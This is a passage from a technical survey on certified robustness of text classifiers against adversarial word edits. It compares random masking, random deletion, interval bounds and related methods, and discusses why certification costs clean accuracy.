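SAFER reached 87.35% certified accuracy on 1,250 IMDB reviews, but most of its advantage over interval bounds came from using BERT. When both methods used a convolutional network and the same synonym lists, SAFER scored 81.16% and the interval-bound method of Jia and colleagues scored 79.74%. SAFER's lead was wider on Amazon reviews with five possible ratings, at 24.92% to 14.00%, but both figures are low.

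Ye and colleagues also prove that their limit on the vote is the best possible using only the top two vote shares, because for any such pair of shares, some base classifier reaches the worst case. BERT is unlikely to be that classifier, so SAFER is probably more robust than its certificates show, but proving this would require looking inside the model.

### Random masking

Zeng and colleagues' RanMASK hides words instead of replacing them with other words. Each copy keeps a few randomly chosen words and has a mask symbol in place of each remaining word. BERT suits this task because part of its original training was guessing masked words. The certificate needs no synonym list because the mask symbol is the same whatever word it hides.

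Suppose a text has *h* words, *k* of them stay visible in each copy, and the attacker changes *d* words. The chance that a copy shows at least one changed word is

$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{h}{k}$$

For a 40-word news item with four visible words, Δ is 0.43 if the attacker changes five words. A label with 95% of the votes keeps at least 52%, so it still wins. With six changed words, Δ is 0.49 and the guaranteed share drops to 46%, which is too low for a certificate.

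This calculation assumes that every copy showing a changed word switches its vote from the winning label to another. Some of those copies may already have voted for another label, so Zeng and colleagues multiply Δ by β, the share of those copies that voted for the winning label. With β = 0.9, the news item would also pass with six changed words, because 0.95 − 0.9 × 0.49 is 0.509, which is above 0.5.

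They estimate β by sampling, but the attacker chooses which words to change and may pick those that most strongly support the correct label. Copies showing these words vote for that label more often than average. A β averaged over random positions could therefore be too low for such an attack, and the certificate could be wrong. Setting β to 1 avoids this risk but gives a smaller radius.

Masking cannot certify robustness to inserted or deleted words. Each masked copy has the same number of positions as the original text, so a 40-word text and a 41-word text have no copies in common.

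### Random deletion

RS-Del, by Huang and colleagues, deletes each word with the same probability *p*. Texts of different lengths can therefore produce the same copy. For example, "acting really dull" could come from "the acting was really dull" or "the acting was not really dull". Deletion alone is enough to certify robustness to insertions, deletions and substitutions.

Let *m* be the winning label's share of the votes, and suppose the attacker substitutes *r* words. All *r* positions disappear from a copy with probability *pʳ*. Such copies are equally likely for both texts and get the same labels. The others make up a share of 1 − *pʳ*, and at worst the label loses all of them, so its new share is at least

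$$m - (1 - p^r) = m - 1 + p^r$$

If the attacker inserts *r* words instead, a copy loses all of them with probability *pʳ* and then looks like a copy of the original, so the label keeps at least *pʳm* of the votes. If the attacker removes *r* words, the new copies look like the original copies that happened to lose the same words, and the label's share is at least 1 − (1 − *m*)/*pʳ*. Both bounds are at least as high as the one for substitutions wherever that bound is positive. Huang and colleagues prove that *m* − 1 + *pʳ* is a lower bound for any mixture of *r* edits.

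The deletion rate therefore has a large effect on the radius. Suppose a label has 95% of the votes and needs more than half to win. With *p* = 0.9, the label is guaranteed a share of at least 0.95 − 1 + 0.59 = 0.54 after five edits and 0.48 after six, so the certificate covers five edits. With *p* = 0.5, a single edit lowers the guaranteed share to 0.45, so there is no certificate.

At *p* = 0.9, the same vote would certify six edits if the attacker could only insert words, and 21 if the attacker could only remove them. Removals do less damage because the base classifier already works on copies with most words missing.

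The limit is conservative because the proof counts every copy of the altered text that contains an edited word as a vote against the label, although the classifier would probably still give many of them that label. The exact worst case is too hard to calculate because one short copy can arise from a longer text in several ways.

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on malware detection, where a classifier reads a program as a sequence of bytes. With 99.5% of the bytes deleted from each copy, the certified accuracy was 91% for up to 128 edited bytes. Testing all such edits would take more than 10^308 runs of the model. They also found that 83% of the matches made by a set of detection rules used in industry depended on fewer than 128 bytes. An attacker could therefore evade most of those rules with fewer edits than RS-Del can certify. However, the median certified radius at this deletion rate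 was only 0.06% of the file size.

RS-Del can also strengthen its guarantee for malicious files by weakening the one for harmless files. This is useful because malware authors want their programs to pass as harmless, while few people want a harmless program to look malicious. If a smaller share of votes is enough for the label "malicious", an attacker has to change more votes to escape it. This adjustment raised the median radius for malicious files from 137 bytes to as much as 582 with no loss of accuracy. A spam filter could use it too.

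### How the deletion rate limits the radius

CERT-ED adapts random deletion to classification with more than two labels. It requires the top label to lead the runner-up by at least 2(1 − *pʳ*). This is SAFER's condition with the deletion rate in place of the word overlaps.

Even a unanimous vote gives a lead of only 1, so *pʳ* has to stay above one half. This sets a maximum radius for each deletion rate, regardless of the model's quality or the text's length. The table compares this maximum with the median radius that Huang and colleagues measured on four of their five datasets. SpamAssassin is a set of emails, and LUN is a set of reliable and unreliable news articles.

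| Words deleted | Maximum radius | AG News (38 words on average) | IMDB (231 words) | SpamAssassin (228 words) | LUN (270 words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 90% | 6 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 13 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| 99% | 68 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 19 |

For emails and LUN articles, the median radius equals the maximum at deletion rates of 80% and 90%. The votes on most of these texts are so one-sided that the deletion rate alone determines the radius. For malware, the median is within four bytes of the maximum at every rate tested. A larger radius in these experiments therefore mainly reflects a higher deletion rate.

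Film reviews are about as long as the emails but have much smaller radii. At a deletion rate of 90%, a radius of two implies that the winning label for a typical review received only about 70% to 77% of the votes. A random tenth of an email is usually enough to recognise spam, but a random tenth of a review may omit the few words that express an opinion. On AG News, deleting 99% of the words leaves less than one word per copy on average, and the classifier does no better than guessing.

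Huang and colleagues also ran RanMASK with the same base model. At a rate of 90%, its median radius was one edit larger than CERT-ED's on AG News and equal on the other datasets in the table. But RanMASK's radius counts only substitutions, so at equal radii CERT-ED's certificate covers many more texts. Masking may have an advantage on short texts because it preserves the position of each remaining word. Deletion is faster because its copies are much shorter; RanMASK took about four times as long per film review.

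### Deleting more from longer texts

A fixed deletion rate treats a 900-word review like a 90-word one, although a tenth of the longer review contains far more evidence. AdaptDel, from Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptDel*, raises the rate with the length |*x*| of the text. In their main experiments the rate is

$$\psi(x) = \max\left(p_{\min},\; 1 - \frac{k}{|x|}\right)$$

For IMDB, the minimum deletion rate is 90% and *k* is 23. Reviews of up to 230 words lose 90% of their words, and longer reviews lose more, so that their copies keep about 23 words. A 460-word review loses 95%, which raises the maximum number of substitutions that a certificate can cover from 6 to 13.

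The proof becomes harder because inserting a word changes the length of the text and so the deletion rate for every other word. The original and edited texts are then no longer equally likely to produce a short copy that contains none of the edited words. Huang and colleagues calculate how these probabilities change and assume that the label's original votes came from the copies that help it least after the edit. For each radius, they check every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions, and stop when one could change the label. This part takes less than 5% of the running time, so almost all the time is still spent running the model.

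A second version, AdaptDel+, divides texts into groups by length and searches for the number of words to keep in each group that gives the largest radius at which certified accuracy on training texts stays above a target. The target is 40% for Yelp reviews and 75% for the other datasets. The search takes 8 to 12 hours per dataset, but a developer only has to do it once.

The table gives the average certified radius in words, counting misclassified texts as zero. The percentages are the lowest deletion rates allowed.

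| Dataset | CERT-ED, 90% | AdaptDel, 90% | AdaptDel, 95% | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.75 | 0.99 | 1.41 | 0.77 |
| IMDB | 2.35 | 2.86 | 4.26 | 2.77 |
| SpamAssassin | 5.03 | 6.25 | 11.58 | 12.35 |
| LUN | 4.94 | 5.65 | 9.64 | 10.69 |

Huang and colleagues report an average improvement of more than 50% over earlier methods. But at the same minimum rate of 90%, AdaptDel's radius is only 14% to 32% larger than CERT-ED's. The biggest gains come from AdaptDel+ on emails and LUN articles, where radii more than double.

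Much of that gain seems to come from deleting more words, and less from matching the deletion rate to the text's length. AdaptDel+ can delete up to 99% of a text, while CERT-ED's rate was fixed at 90% in this comparison. Raising AdaptDel's minimum rate to 95% gives nearly the same radii as AdaptDel+ on emails and LUN articles and larger radii on both sets of reviews, but lowers clean accuracy somewhat. A fairer test would tune CERT-ED's fixed rate for each dataset just as carefully.

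The larger radii did not make AdaptDel noticeably harder to attack. In tests on 200 texts from each of three datasets, it did about as well as CERT-ED against five attacks. Under TextFooler, for example, accuracy on IMDB was 48.5% for AdaptDel and 53.0% for CERT-ED, a difference that could be due to chance. Attacks on film reviews often change more words than either method can certify, so certifying one more edit makes little difference to whether they succeed.

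### Reordering, latent vectors and search rankings

Text-CRS, the method of Zhang and colleagues, matches its random changes to the operation it certifies. For deletions, it shuffles the word vectors and replaces some of them with blanks. For insertions, it shuffles the vectors and adds random noise to them. The resulting certificate holds within limits on both how much the vectors change and how far the words move in total.

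Huang and colleagues argue that Text-CRS's deletion guarantee fails to cover even a single deletion at an arbitrary position. Suppose a text fills a 50-word input and an attacker removes the first word. The other 49 words each move forward one place, and a blank moves 49 places to the end, for a total of 98 places. For an input of this length, Text-CRS can certify a total of at most 50, even with a unanimous vote. A deletion near the end moves fewer words and may still fall within the limit. Text-CRS therefore certifies some deletions, but its deletion radius does not guarantee robustness to removing that many words from arbitrary positions.

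CISS, which appeared in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), leaves the words alone and adds noise to the latent vector that a network computes from them. One advantage is that the developer doesn't have to design a new kind of random change for each attack. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the 2019 result of Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter guarantees that a label with vote share *m* still wins after any shift of the vector shorter than

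$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(m)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. A share of 0.95 gives 1.64σ. This is a distance between vectors, so a guarantee about words also requires a limit on how far any permitted swap can move the latent vector. Computing that limit means looking inside the part of the network that comes before the noise.

*RobustMask* (2025) applies random masking to search engines, where an attacker edits a web page to make it rank higher. A ranking model can compare two pages and decide which one answers a query better. Repeating the comparison with randomly masked copies of the edited page gives a set of votes. Suppose a 40-word page wins 5% of the votes against a top-ten page before the edit. With four words visible in each copy, changing five words can affect at most 43% of the votes, so the edited page wins at most 48% and still loses.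 If it loses to ten pages this way, those five changes cannot lift it into the top ten.

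## How much accuracy certified text classifiers lose

Training for interval bounds and voting over altered copies can both lower clean accuracy, because they change how a classifier treats unaltered text. The table compares ordinary and certifiable versions of the same model within each paper. It does not rank methods across papers, because the datasets, permitted changes and measures of robustness differ from row to row.

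| Source | Model and data | Permitted changes | Clean accuracy (%), ordinary → certifiable | Robustness, ordinary → certifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | CNN, IMDB | Every word, from synonym lists | 89 → 81 | 0.1% → 74.2% certified |
| Jia and colleagues | Sum of word vectors, SNLI | Same, second sentence only | 83 → 79 | 2.3% → 72.7% certified |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | CNN, film-review sentences | Three typos | 79.8 → 74.2 | 10.3% → 73.1% robust |
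| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | CNN, film-review sentences | Three synonym swaps | 84.8 → 81.7 | 69.8% → 76.5% robust |
| Huang and colleagues, 2019 | CNN, AG News | Two typos | 89.5 → 87.6 | 65.1% → 87.1% robust |
| Abad Rocamora and colleagues | CNN, film-review sentences | One character edit | 87.2 → 66.6 | 0% → 7.2% certified |
| Ye and colleagues | BERT, IMDB | Every word, from synonym lists | 91 → at least 87.35 | 87.35% certified |
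| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | RoBERTa, Yelp | Any word edits | 69.3 → 57.0 | Average radius 1.0 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | RoBERTa, IMDB | Any word edits | 93.5 → 88.0 | Average radius 2.9 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | RoBERTa, SpamAssassin | Any word edits | 98.0 → 97.7 | Average radius 6.3 |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | RoBERTa, LUN | Any word edits | 99.2 → 97.9 | Average radius 5.7 |

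The 2025 rows are for AdaptDel with a minimum deletion rate of 90%. Two dataset names are wrong in the published table of clean accuracies, so the names here come from a second table in the same paper that repeats the AdaptDel figures.

Ye and colleagues do not give the clean accuracy of their smoothed BERT, but it must be at least the certified accuracy of 87.35%. If BERT's 91% accuracy without voting also holds for the reviews they certified, voting lowered clean accuracy by at most about 3.7 points.

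The losses range from 0.3 points on spam to 20.6 points on film-review sentences with LipsLev, the method of Abad Rocamora and colleagues. A classifier that always gives the same label scores 55.7% on those sentences. Ordinary training beats that by 31.5 points and certifiable training by 10.9, so certifiable training removes about two thirds of the network's advantage over a constant answer. A version of LipsLev that measures vector size differently certified 10.7% of sentences, and its clean accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 86.1% to 65.6%.

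An eight-point loss in accuracy like the one on IMDB was not unusual in 2019. Jia and colleagues mention that the best robust classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, had 85% clean accuracy, while comparable ordinary models exceeded 96%. They could also lose less accuracy by giving the worst-case term less weight in training, but the model would then be less robust.

### Certified against adversarial training

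Adversarial training is a cheaper alternative. In the 2019 experiments of Huang and colleagues, it lowered clean accuracy by 0.8 points in the typo test on film-review sentences and raised it slightly in the other two tests. Compared with adversarial training, certified training gave up *c* points of clean accuracy and gained *r* points of robust accuracy. If attackers alter a share *q* of the texts and always find a damaging variant where one exists, certified training gives more correct answers overall when

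$$q > \frac{c}{c + r}$$

| Test | Clean accuracy given up | Robust accuracy gained | Share of attacked texts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three typos, film-review sentences | 4.8 | 47.3 | 9% |
| Two typos, AG News | 2.9 | 5.5 | 35% |
| Three synonym swaps, film-review sentences | 3.3 | 1.9 | 63% |

Real attackers miss some damaging variants, which raises these thresholds. For synonym swaps in short sentences, certified training would therefore rarely gain as much accuracy as it loses, although it still provides a proof of robustness.

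### How the loss grows with randomness

Voting methods have a setting for how heavily they alter each copy. For SAFER, it is the maximum number *K* of words in each replacement set. Ye and colleagues tried five values with a CNN on IMDB:

| *K* | Clean accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | Correct but not certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47 | 65.58 | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48 | 77.32 | 11.16 |
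| 100 | 88.09 | 81.16 | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83 | 79.98 | 4.85 |
| 1000 | 67.54 | 65.13 | 2.41 |

Raising *K* from 20 to 100 adds 15.6 points of certified accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by only 0.4 points. Above 100, both fall. The share of reviews that are classified correctly but not certified keeps shrinking, but only because the classifier gets so many more reviews wrong. Of these five settings, only 50 and 100 make sense, since for each of the others, another setting is at least as good on one measure and better on the other. The sweep does not include an unsmoothed CNN, so it shows how the loss of clean accuracy changes with *K* but not the total loss from smoothing.

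Raising the deletion rate also enlarges the certified radius and lowers accuracy, by amounts that depend on the task. With a minimum deletion rate of 50%, AdaptDel had slightly higher clean accuracy than unsmoothed RoBERTa on three of the four datasets, including IMDB (94.6% against 93.5%), but its average certified radius was about half a word or less. Raising the minimum from 90% to 95% lowered clean accuracy on SpamAssassin by 0.04 points and added 5.3 words to the average radius. On Yelp, where the classifier predicts one of five star ratings, the same change lowered clean accuracy by 8.6 points and added 0.4 words.

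### Masking on AG News

The method in *MaskPure* hides random words, fills the gaps using a language model, and then takes a vote. The paper compares the method's accuracy and median certified radius on AG News with published figures for RanMASK, which leaves the gaps unfilled. The last column, which is not from the paper, gives the largest radius the proof allows for a 40-word item.

| Words masked | RanMASK accuracy (%) | RanMASK radius | MaskPure accuracy (%) | MaskPure radius | Largest possible radius |
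|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | – | 96.0 | 1 | 0 |
| 30% | – | – | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 40% | 96.2 | 1 | 96.2 | 1 | 0 |
| 50% | 95.7 | 1 | 95.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 60% | 95.7 | 2 | 94.0 | 2 | 1 |
| 70% | 94.5 | 2 | 93.1 | 2 | 1 |
| 80% | 92.0 | 3 | – | – | 3 |
| 90% | 91.1 | 5 | – | – | 6 |

This comparison is not entirely fair, as the MaskPure paper notes, because RanMASK's figures come from RoBERTa and MaskPure's from BERT. The difference in models may explain why RanMASK is 0.3 to 1.7 points more accurate at masking rates of 50% to 70%. The two methods have the same radius at every masking rate reported for both, and MaskPure's figures stop at 70%. This weakens the paper's claim that MaskPure is more efficient because it reaches its largest radius at a lower masking rate.

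Most of the radii are larger than the proof allows. If an attacker changes one word, the probability that a copy hides that word equals the masking rate, and the proof can rely only on votes from copies that hide it. At a masking rate of 40%, the proof can guarantee the winning label at most 40% of the votes, which is less than the half it needs. Overcounting by one word in both methods would explain every inconsistency in the table. In the CERT-ED experiments, an independent run of RanMASK at a 90% masking rate gave a median radius of four words on AG News instead of five.

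The radii don't affect the accuracy figures, but they do affect how to interpret them. Light masking doesn't lower accuracy on AG News, where an undefended BERT scored 95.9%, but it cannot certify any item at masking rates below 50%. At a 90% masking rate, where certificates cover several words, RanMASK's accuracy is five percentage points lower than at 40%.

### Claims of little or no loss

Compared with unsmoothed RoBERTa, AdaptDel loses 12.3 points of clean accuracy on Yelp and 5.5 on IMDB. Huang and colleagues describe it as having "little to no degradation in clean accuracy", but they compare it with earlier smoothed classifiers, which had already lost accuracy. AdaptDel+, which tunes the deletion rate by length, is also less accurate on LUN than the earlier CERT-ED, at 95.1% against 98.2%.

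Bouri and Saoud report that their growth-bound penalty, which limits how strongly the output can react to each input, raised clean accuracy in three of four tests. In the same tests, the interval-bound training of Jia and colleagues lowered it by 8 to 20 points.

| Clean accuracy (%) | IMDB, CNN | IMDB, LSTM | Yahoo! Answers, CNN | Yahoo! Answers, LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 89.7 | 89.1 | 72.6 | 74.7 |
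| Growth bounds | 90.2 | 89.6 | 72.8 | 73.0 |
| Interval bounds | 81.7 | 77.6 | 63.1 | 54.3 |

As an empirical defence, the growth-bound penalty looks better than interval bounds under all three attacks tested. A CNN trained on IMDB with the penalty kept between 76.3% and 84.3% accuracy, depending on the attack, while one trained with interval bounds kept about 76% under each.

However, these results do not show that a classifier can gain a guarantee without losing accuracy. Bouri and Saoud's figures measure accuracy under attack, although they call it "certified robust accuracy". The growth-bound network might be certifiably robust on far fewer reviews than the 74.2% that Jia and colleagues certified with their interval-trained CNN.

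Bouri and colleagues summarise the clean accuracy of their later method, which adds a penalty on curvature, as competitive. This is a weaker claim than the one made for growth bounds alone, which were reported to improve accuracy.

### Training and running costs

Interval-bound training is slower than ordinary training, especially for networks that read word by word. Bouri and Saoud report that one pass through IMDB with interval bounds took 5 seconds for a CNN and almost 5 minutes for an LSTM. With growth bounds, the CNN took 2 seconds and the LSTM took 25.

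Training on copies with most words deleted can be as cheap as ordinary training, because the copies are so short. Huang and colleagues list the number of passes and the time for each, which gives these totals for RoBERTa on IMDB:

| Training method | Passes | Seconds per pass | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30 | 258 | 2.2 |
| RanMASK | 60 | 341 | 5.7 |
| CERT-ED | 65 | 128 | 2.3 |
| AdaptDel | 85 | 50 | 1.2 |
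| AdaptDel+ | 140 | 73 | 2.8 |

The total for AdaptDel+ leaves out its 12 hours of tuning.

The main computational burden of a smoothed classifier is running it. At the measured speeds, certifying a million film reviews on one GPU would take about 38 days with CERT-ED, 21 with AdaptDel+ and 154 with RanMASK. The small interval-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues would take less than an hour and a half, although on different hardware. Smoothed classifiers would need about a fifth as many model runs to produce labels without certificates.

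### Losses hidden by an average

When a classifier is already very accurate, a small drop in accuracy can mean many more mistakes. On LUN, AdaptDel+ is about four percentage points less accurate than unsmoothed RoBERTa, but it mislabels almost six times as many articles (4.91% compared with 0.84%).

The extra errors may also fall mostly on one class. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 emails are spam, and certification lowers a filter's accuracy by two percentage points, or 20 emails. If all 20 are spam, the filter lets through an additional fifth of the spam. If all 20 are legitimate, it blocks about another 2% of legitimate emails.

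Huang and colleagues note that smoothing every input with the same noise level produced unequal accuracy across classes in earlier work. They do not report accuracy by class for their own classifiers, and the main results of the other papers compared here are also overall figures. The tuning procedure for AdaptDel+ does not prevent unequal accuracy, since a classifier could meet the procedure's 75% target for certified accuracy while doing very badly on a rare class.

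### The gap to stronger models

An operator would compare a certified classifier with the best available alternative, which may have a different design. On IMDB, the interval-trained CNN of Jia and colleagues is 81% accurate, compared with 93.5% for the unsmoothed RoBERTa in the AdaptDel experiments. Roughly 4.5 points of that gap come from using a CNN and eight from training it for certificates, though this split is approximate because the figures come from different papers. The best LipsLev network is 74.6% accurate on IMDB, about 19 points below RoBERTa.

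In 2019, Jia and colleagues left open the problem of achieving provable robustness together with state-of-the-art clean accuracy. Voting has narrowed the gap because it works with any base model, and smoothed RoBERTa reaches 88% on IMDB. But RoBERTa also dates from 2019, and none of these comparisons includes a current large language model, so the gap between certified classifiers and the best classifier an operator could use today may be larger. Voting could certify a current large language model too, but the operator would have to pay for thousands of model calls per text.

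## Whether the loss of accuracy is unavoidable

Certified text classifiers usually label unaltered text less accurately than ordinary ones, by anything from a fraction of a point to about 20 points. Whether better methods could remove this loss depends on its cause. There are four main explanations:

- Fragile evidence: some of the most useful evidence for the label is evidence that an attacker can change, and a classifier that ignores it is less accurate.
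- Conflicting labels: the perturbation set joins texts whose correct labels differ, so no classifier can be both right and robust on all of them.
- Loose proofs: an accurate and robust classifier exists, but training for a loose bound rules it out or fails to find it.
- Lost information: voting methods hide or replace so many words that the rest no longer settle the label.

A better method might avoid the accuracy loss caused by loose proofs and lost information, since these are faults of particular methods, but fragile evidence and conflicting labels would limit any method.

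### Fragile evidence

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed an artificial task in which accuracy and robustness provably conflict. The label is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time. Each of *d* weak features is a random number with variance 1 whose average is η times the label. A single weak feature is almost useless, but with *d* = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a classifier that averages all of them is right 99.9% of the time.

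An attacker who shifts every feature by 2η, or 0.06, can make the weak features look as if they came from the opposite class, and the averaging classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

No classifier can do much better on both measures. On unaltered inputs the strong feature is wrong 5% of the time, and a classifier can exceed 95% accuracy only by siding with the weak features in some of those cases. But the attack creates the same disagreement on the 95% of inputs where the strong feature is right. Siding with the weak features therefore gains at most 5 points of clean accuracy and puts 95 points of robust accuracy at risk. If the strong feature is right with probability *p*, Tsipras and colleagues prove that a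 classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With *p* = 0.95, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% clean accuracy can have at most 76%. More training data would not raise these limits, because the calculation already uses the true probabilities. A film review could have a similar structure, with an explicit verdict as the strong feature and hundreds of small choices of wording as the weak ones.

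Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split robust error, which is one minus robust accuracy, into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but would get wrong after some permitted change. In the 2019 experiment by Huang and colleagues with three typos per sentence, certified training raised natural error from 20.2% to 25.8% and cut boundary error from 69.5% to 1.1%.

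The equation holds for every classifier, so it does not prove that accuracy and robustness conflict. The same paper shows that they can with an example that divides a line into strips of width ε with alternating labels and lets the attacker move any point by ε. A perfectly accurate classifier has 0% natural error but 100% robust error, because the attacker can always move a point into the next strip. A classifier that always answers "positive" has 50% natural error and 50% robust error. Moving a point into the next strip also changes its correct label, so the example illustrates conflicting labels more than fragile evidence.

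### Separated classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real image classes are too far apart for accuracy and robustness to conflict. Suppose any two inputs with different labels are at least 2*r* apart, and a classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. If an attacker moves an input by less than *r*, it is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from every other. The label stays correct, so the classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to every change smaller than *r*.

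They measured this separation in four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images with different labels differ by 0.212 in at least one pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, while attacks in the literature usually change each value by at most 0.031. The other datasets were also separated, apart from a few duplicate or very noisy images. The classes in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial task overlap, and the bound they proved applies only when the attacker can shift each weak feature by the full distance between its two class averages.

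Mangal and colleagues extend the argument to certification, holding that when classes are separated, there is no theoretical tradeoff between accuracy, robustness and efficient certification. The nearest-class classifier scores an input by its distance to each class. These distances can't change faster than the input moves, so the gap between two scores gives a certificate directly. But computing them requires knowing every possible member of each class, which nobody does, so the construction proves that a good classifier exists without showing how to train one.

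The proof uses only the triangle inequality, so it also works for edit distance. A dataset of long reviews would probably pass the test, because two 200-word reviews by different people are rarely within a few edits of each other. But the set of all possible reviews is not separated, since changing "dull" to "brilliant" takes only one edit and can reverse the label. Separation in a text dataset therefore shows that high robust accuracy on it is possible, but not that it is desirable.

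*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) proves a limit on how much accuracy very flexible classifiers lose when they are made robust. It compares the most accurate possible classifier with the most robust one when an attacker can move inputs by ε. If the accurate classifier's decision boundary is smooth, the two classifiers' boundaries are at most a constant times ε apart. If that boundary has corners, the limit is a constant times √ε. The paper contrasts this result with earlier proofs that accuracy and robustness conflict for linear classifiers, where the restriction to simple models caused the loss.

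This is reassuring for tiny changes to pixels, but a word swap can't be made arbitrarily small. The finite-data version of the theorem also assumes a number of examples that grows as $\varepsilon^{-Cd}$, where *d* is the number of values in the input and *C* is between 1.5 and 3. For a single word vector of 300 numbers and ε = 0.1, that is at least 10^450 examples.

### Too little data

A good robust classifier may also exist but be hard to learn from the available examples. Yang and colleagues found signs of this in adversarially trained image networks. One labelled 99.8% of the CIFAR-10 training images correctly but only 83.5% of the test images, compared with 100% and 93.8% for an ordinary network. Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, it raised one robust network's clean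 accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%.

In *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) use linear models to show how limited data can cause the loss of accuracy even when every altered example keeps its correct label. They give synonym replacement as an example of such an alteration.

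Suppose an outcome depends on two unrelated features with true weights of 1 and 0. A model that is fitted with the smallest possible weights, and has no data on either feature, sets both to 0. It is then trained on a correct extra example in which both features equal 1 and the outcome is 1. The smallest weights that fit are ½ and ½. If the features have variances of 1 and 9 in practice, the average squared error rises from 1 to 2.5. The error rises because the second feature, which has no effect on the outcome, now has a weight of ½ and varies a lot. With enough examples to determine both weights, the problem disappears.

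Raghunathan and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced clean accuracy less as the training set grew. Tsipras and colleagues had reported nearly the opposite, most clearly on handwritten digits, where adversarial training improved clean accuracy with few examples and reduced it with many. Both patterns fit a theoretical analysis by Min and others, in which the loss of accuracy first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks. If the attacker is strong enough to change the correct answer, though, the loss of accuracy remains even with infinite data.

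Unlabelled data can reduce the loss of accuracy. In robust self-training, an ordinary model labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a second model then trains for robustness on these and the original labelled data. With 500,000 extra images, this raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.8% and accuracy under attack from 45.8% to 58.5%. An ordinary model trained without the extra images scored 95.2% on clean images, so the loss fell from 7.9 points to 3.4. A fairer comparison is with an ordinary model that also used the extra images, which scored 96.4%, so the remaining loss is 4.6 points.

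*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), which measures the certified accuracy of Lipschitz-limited networks, also stresses the amount of training data. Unlabelled film reviews are easy to collect, so developers of certified text classifiers could try adding them to their training data.

### When a synonym list joins opposite texts

Suppose half of all reviews are positive. The word "warm" appears in 90% of the positive reviews and 10% of the negative ones, "tepid" appears in all the others, and nothing else in the text helps. If the synonym list allows an attacker to swap the two words, the results are:

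| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, swap allowed | Robust accuracy, swap not allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Warm" means positive | 90% | 0% | 90% |
| Always positive | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With the swap allowed, no classifier can have a robust accuracy above 50%, however large the network or tight the proof, because any classifier that treats the two words differently fails on every review. Removing the pair from the list gives the word-based classifier 90% on both measures.

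In a real dataset, the loss depends on how many texts rely on such a pair. Suppose 950 of 1,000 reviews contain enough other evidence that the classifier gets them right under every permitted change, and the remaining 50 depend on "warm" and "tepid". A classifier that uses these words has 99.5% clean accuracy and 95% robust accuracy, while one that ignores them has 97.5% on both. A few bad entries in a synonym list can lower clean accuracy by a couple of points, even if most texts are unaffected.

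The arithmetic is much the same as in Tsipras and colleagues' task, but the remedy depends on how people read the altered text. If readers would change their judgement when "warm" becomes "tepid", the list is wrong and the developer can correct it. If they would not, the classifier was relying on a correlation that readers ignore, and making it robust does sacrifice some accuracy.

### Training for a loose proof

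In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, the CNN with interval-bound training labelled only 86% of its own training reviews correctly, while the ordinary CNN labelled 89% of unseen reviews correctly. The certified CNN would therefore have been three points behind even if it had done as well on new reviews as on its training set. The image networks above, by contrast, fitted their training data almost perfectly and lost accuracy on new images.

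Making the network deeper or wider did not fix the underfitting. Jia and colleagues suggest that the permitted swaps may act like noise, but note that a large enough model should still be able to fit the training set. They suggest that better optimisation and tighter bounds might help. Size could still matter in other settings. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) presents a "law of robustness" for classifiers, under which fitting the data with stable predictions requires far more parameters than fitting the data alone.

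Tighter bounds do not necessarily reduce the loss of accuracy. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same network to recognise handwritten digits with several kinds of bound. They measured each bound's tightness by how much it could certify on an ordinary network.

| Bound used in training | Tightness | Certified accuracy after training |
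|---|---|---|
| Intervals (IBP) | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP (R) | 2.15 | 75.4% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

Training with intervals, the loosest bound, produced the best certified accuracy. But hBox can certify anything that intervals can, so the best possible network for hBox is at least as good as the best one for intervals. Jovanović and colleagues conclude that good networks exist for the tighter bounds, but that training with those bounds fails to find them.

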